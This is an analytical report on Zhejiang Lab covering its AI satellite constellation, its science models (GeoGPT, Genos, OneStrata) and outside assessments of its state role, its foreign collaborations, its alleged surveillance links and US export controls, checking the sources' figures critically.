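The fourth mission has the most visible result. On 14 May 2025 a Long March 2D rocket launched 12 satellites, the first of the Three-Body Computing Constellation (三体计算星座). The name refers to the Sun, the Moon and the Earth.

The constellation is meant to relieve a bottleneck in getting data down from orbit. A satellite has less than ten minutes of contact with a given ground station on each pass, and according to Zhejiang Daily, less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. An onboard computer can process the data first and send only the result, such as a forest fire's position instead of a long series of images. Laser links of up to 100 gigabits a second let the satellites share the work. Each laser has to hit a receiver about the size of a teacup, up to 1,500 km away, while both satellites move at around 7 km a second.

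According to the newspaper, the lab puts computing power at up to 744 trillion operations a second (TOPS) for one satellite and 5,000 trillion for all 12. If all 12 had the maximum, the total would be about 8,900 trillion, so most of them must have less. If these are 8-bit operations, as is usual for figures in TOPS, the first batch has about the computing power of eight A100 chips, or a single server. That is a lot for satellites, which have limited power and cooling, and it is enough to run the constellation's 8-billion-parameter AI model. But it is premature to call the constellation a supercomputer in space. Even the full constellation, with 1,000 satellites by 2035 and 200 times the computing power, would match only about 1,600 A100s on the same assumption.

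Jiang Yun reports that by February 2026, after nine months of tests, the satellites had achieved networking in orbit, but does not give actual data rates or say how long the links held. Xinhua counted 20 AI models on the satellites in July. By November there were 28 models and 17 satellites, and Jiang Yun ranked the constellation first in the world for computing power in space, without giving figures for any competitor. One of the newer satellites came from a group of partners that included the chipmaker MetaX and a Hangzhou university, so the lab no longer has to build every satellite itself. It will need such help to meet its 2035 target, which requires about 110 satellites a year. The lab and its partners added five in the 18 months after the first launch.

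### Models for single sciences

GeoGPT, the lab's model for earth science, reads papers and geological maps, extracts data from them and answers questions. The lab released it openly in April 2025 at the annual meeting of the European Geosciences Union. The lab reports more than 60,000 users in 145 countries and regions, up from 56,000 in July 2026. UNESCO has included the GeoGPT programme in its decade of science for sustainable development, which recognises the plan but does not evaluate the model's answers.

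GeoGPT is now part of a national base, led by the lab, for trying out AI in earth science. Zhejiang Daily's *让AI学会“探秘地球”* (2026) credits the base with more than 3 petabytes of data and over 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Nanjing University and the lab have also used GeoGPT to build OneStrata, a model for dating rock layers. They hope to date events in the Earth's history to within tens of thousands of years instead of about a million, but the article reports no test of this. It also says the team used fossil data on 100,000 genera and nearly 20,000 species. Those numbers cannot both be right, since every genus contains at least one species. Chen Hang co-wrote both this article and the newspaper's 2022 article about the reactor.

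For OneAstronomy, a foundation model for astronomy, Jiang Yun gives only its origin in a seed class with the National Astronomical Observatories.

The lab and BGI's institute released Genos, a human genome model, in October 2025. A joint team of about 130 people trained it on 636 nearly complete human genomes. Many earlier models relied mainly on a reference genome, which cannot show how people differ. The team found that training on more individuals made the model better at recognising human genetic variants. Genos has around 10 billion parameters, divided among "experts" that specialise in different inputs, and it can read a million DNA bases at a time while still distinguishing individual bases. People's Daily calls it the first human genome model of its size and says the team has worked with nearly 40 hospitals, universities and other institutions, but the newspaper reports no resulting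 diagnosis or drug.

The developers acknowledge that the model has limits. Liu Shiping, a chief scientist at BGI's institute, told the newspaper that current models do not yet understand the human genome deeply. A million bases is only about one three-thousandth of a person's genome. Liu Junchen, one of the lab's researchers, is working on a form of memory that would select the most representative parts of the whole genome, so that the model can use them when it reads a short stretch.

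## How outside observers read the lab and its shift

Jiang Yun's account of the refocusing relies on the lab's own managers, so outside opinion would be a useful check. A German think tank, the US Commerce Department and a human rights group have examined Zhejiang Lab or its closest counterpart in Shenzhen. None of them assesses the refocusing, nor does the press coverage of the human rights group's findings. Their judgements concern what kind of institution the lab is, so applying them to the change that began in 2023 takes some inference.

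### State missions and scientific freedom

The lab's managers presented the end of the PI system as a way to stop the hoarding of resources. A more critical reading is that a provincial lab took away its investigators' freedom so that it could carry out missions set by the state.

The evidence for this reading mainly concerns Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, describes the lab as a "new type of research and development institution" (新型研发机构) that the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018. A longer MERICS brief, *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, explains that the state expects such institutions to achieve breakthroughs in new technologies and to link laboratories with the market. According to its website, Peng Cheng Lab puts into practice the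 "whole-of-nation system", in which the state brings leading organisations together to work on problems that China's leaders have chosen.

Zhejiang Lab, with its provincial founder and its early hope of becoming a national laboratory, looks much the same from outside.

Neither MERICS text discusses how much freedom Peng Cheng's scientists have. MERICS does see a tension between state steering and bottom-up innovation, but it is writing about companies, which may not want to share computing power with competitors. One could reasonably expect a similar tension among scientists, but MERICS offers no evidence of it.

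A good reply is that the reform may have taken much freedom from the team heads but little from other staff. The PI system gives freedom mainly to the principal investigators, and a junior researcher in one of the lab's 32 old centres presumably worked on whatever the head of the team had chosen. Wang Jian also says that the lab chose its "one thing" itself, which is harder to accept at face value because the lab depends on the province for money. It would help to know who proposes a new mission and how many team leaders left after July 2023.

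State missions do not necessarily cut scientists off from foreign colleagues. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that Peng Cheng researchers wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022. That is about 1.5% of the nearly 37,000 such papers that MERICS (2023) counts for all of China in those years, although the lab opened only in 2018.

### One part of a national computing pool

Another reading is that the lab is part of China's effort to get more out of its existing computers. That effort centres on the National Integrated Computing Power Network, which the National Development and Reform Commission, the main state planning agency, launched in 2021. A related plan moves data processing to western China, where land and electricity cost less.

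Peng Cheng Lab and Huawei lead an important part of the network called C2NET (中国算力网), which joins AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers. Gao Wen, Peng Cheng's director, compares it to the electricity supply, saying users will pay for computing power without caring where it comes from. C2NET combines different kinds of chip and is meant to leave less hardware idle. MERICS argues that this could partly make up for the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to the most advanced chips.

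Zhejiang Lab's digital reactor had almost the same aim, and on this reading the lab's theory of intelligent computing expressed a national need in academic terms. The dates only partly support this reading. The lab announced its project to join distant computers in October 2020 and the reactor a year later, so the 2022 controls cannot have prompted either, though they could still have made the work seem more urgent.

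The main text of the MERICS brief does not mention Zhejiang Lab. If the brief's analysis does apply to the lab, the lab also illustrates the risk it describes of rival agencies and regions duplicating each other's work and wasting money. More than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. Two provincial labs each developing a system for pooling different kinds of machines could be healthy competition or an example of what Liu warned against.

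The refocusing fits this reading less well than the reactor did. Peng Cheng Lab works partly as a public utility, because its machines have helped Huawei and Baidu train their language models. Since 2023, Zhejiang Lab has instead put much of its effort into its own large cluster and science models, which is closer to concentrating computing power than to pooling it.

Some Chinese experts wanted the state to organise research teams. Zhang Yunquan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, complained in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. The lab's mission departments resemble such teams on a small scale. But Zhang was talking about the whole country, and by his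 reasoning a provincial lab that trains its own large model could be part of the problem. He is not entirely an outsider, since his institute joined the lab's alliance for the digital reactor in 2021.

The satellites fit the idea of a national computing pool worst of all, because the first 12 would add only about one server's worth of computing power. Zhejiang Daily printed the lab's own computing figures, and MERICS wrote its brief before the launch, so neither provides an independent check on the constellation.

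### The Strategy Risks report

The most critical reading comes from *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a report published on 8 December 2025 by Strategy Risks, a consultancy that sells advice on political risk in China. The report covers Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2018. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the research. Its press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), says that Western universities have worked closely with two labs "embedded in the country's surveillance apparatus". Neither organisation is neutral, but that does not make their counts wrong.

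The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025) reports that the researchers searched tens of thousands of papers, funding records and other documents, dated 2020 to 2025, for foreign co-authors and acknowledged funders. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), a story from The Epoch Times, reports that the two labs published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, and that about 3,000 of those, or 27%, had overseas co-authors.

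Neither the press release nor the news stories divide these totals between the two labs, so Zhejiang Lab's share is unclear. The press release uses the word "overseas", which The Spectator and Fox News changed to "Western". A paper written with a colleague in Singapore would count as overseas but not Western.

US public money seems to have supported only a small part of this work. The Spectator reports 106 acknowledgements of the US National Science Foundation in the papers that Strategy Risks studied. Even if each came from a different co-authored paper, those papers would make up about 3.5% of the 3,000. Including other funders, such as the US National Institutes of Health and the EU's Horizon Europe programme, would raise the share, but the Human Rights Foundation names Horizon Europe in its statements without giving the number of acknowledgements.

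The report also puts the provincial government's funding for the lab itself at $1.25 billion or more, which NTD dates to 2021 to 2023. That is about $417 million a year, or $190,000 a year for each of the 2,200 people who worked there in July 2023. The total is a little over 8 billion yuan, which is plausible compared with the 5 billion and 10 billion yuan quoted in the lab's first two years. It covers only the years up to the start of the refocusing, so it cannot show whether provincial funding rose or fell once the lab had narrowed its work.

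### The alleged links to surveillance

Much of the most direct evidence concerns the Shanghai institute. Its director, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence conglomerate. CETC built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that combines phone data, checkpoints and cameras to pick out people for detention in Xinjiang. In 2024 the Shanghai institute also signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under US sanctions over Xinjiang.

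The foundation reports partnerships between Zhejiang Lab and six institutes of the People's Liberation Army, and NTD reports another with CETC. If the details are accurate, these are serious links. But the press release omits the names of the six institutes and what they did with the lab, and a joint weapons project would matter far more than a shared conference.

The press release and the news stories give a few examples of the lab's research. In 2024 the lab published a paper with Carnegie Mellon University on multi-object tracking, which follows several people or things through a video. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped fund it. The lab was also a listed partner of CAMERA 2.0, a University of Bath programme that received $13 million from UK Research and Innovation. The press release says that CAMERA 2.0 focused on gait recognition, which identifies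 people by how they walk, but does not say that any of the money reached the lab. Strategy Risks notes that Chinese labs rarely receive such grants directly, but argues that they gain knowledge instead.

The accounts do not agree on every example. The Spectator credits Zhejiang Lab with a 2022 optics paper written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partly funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but the press release describes the same collaboration in its passage on SAIRI.

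### What co-authorship can show

Multi-object tracking programs find the objects in each frame of a video and work out which of them were also in the frame before. Self-driving cars need this to predict where pedestrians are going. Bashar, Islam and colleagues (2022) list sports analysis, robotics, biomedical imaging and surveillance as other uses. The press release presents AlphaTracker, one of SAIRI's projects, as capable of monitoring individuals in crowds, whereas NTD and The Spectator explain that it is a tool for studying animal behaviour.

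To show that a joint paper contributed to surveillance, a critic would need to establish that the lab learned something useful from the work, that the knowledge reached an organisation such as CETC, and that the organisation used it in a working system. Co-authorship is some evidence for the first step only. CETC's engineers can also read a published paper without the lab's help.

Strategy Risks could fairly answer that collaborators exchange more than they publish, including code, failed attempts and practical know-how, and that a young researcher who learns tracking from a leading American group takes that skill home. Its report also attributes the risk to "structural embedding with state defense actors" rather than to the content of the papers, and by that reasoning even an innocent project would be a concern.

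The report adds that Chinese security laws oblige every organisation to share information with the state. This is a weaker argument against Zhejiang Lab, because it applies equally to any Chinese university or hospital. Anyone who thinks it is reason enough not to work with the lab would have to oppose nearly all joint research with China.

The sponsors' wording varies. The foundation's release says that the collaborations "risk enabling" human rights abuses, while a Strategy Risks release quoted by Fox News says they "facilitated" them. The published examples support the first claim rather than the second, because none of them traces a result from a joint paper to a system that the police use.

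MERICS had more specific evidence against Peng Cheng Lab. The lab runs one of China's most advanced cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and MERICS reports that the Chinese military is believed to use it to rehearse attacks. Even so, MERICS writes cautiously that the lab's research "could" feed into mass surveillance.

### Responses

The universities had said little by the time the stories appeared. The Epoch Times received no reply from the institutions it contacted, including Carnegie Mellon. Fox News reported that MIT, Harvard and Princeton did not reply when it contacted them. None of the three news stories quotes Zhejiang Lab.

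American academics had already been arguing about research ties with China more broadly. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal research money to scientists with certain links to China. More than 700 academics signed a letter against it. Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organised the letter, said that his work on quantum states of matter depended on Chinese expertise and was very far from any military use. Other opponents called the ban too broad. These objections apply to rules that treat all Chinese partners alike and do not address whether a university should work with a lab that has six military partners.

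### Export controls

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Peng Cheng Lab and Ji Hua Laboratory, another provincial lab in Guangdong, to its Entity List (*Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). Exporters now need a licence to send either lab anything covered by US export rules, and the bureau will normally refuse. The bureau gave one explanation for seven Chinese organisations, citing purchases of US goods for military modernisation and links to work on hypersonic weapons, but did not specify which organisations did which.

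That rule does not name Zhejiang Lab, but many other rules have also changed the list, so the lab could have been added by another one. The Human Rights Foundation, NTD and The Spectator all mention US sanctions on CETC but no US restrictions on the lab. Since a listing would have helped their case, the lab was probably not on the list in December 2025. An unlisted Chinese lab would still face the general US controls on advanced chips.

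### Security and the narrowing of research

None of these critics links the security concerns to the narrowing of the lab's research. The foundation's release and the three news stories treat 2020 to 2025 as a single period and do not mention July 2023. They also omit the constellation, although software that detects forest fires from orbit could be adapted to detect vehicles or ships.

Strategy Risks could split the papers in its data by date and subject to show whether the lab's work on tracking and gait recognition shrank after the lab committed itself to AI for science. The Carnegie Mellon paper came out in 2024, after the refocusing began, but one paper is weak evidence that such work continued, because its authors could have started it under the old system.
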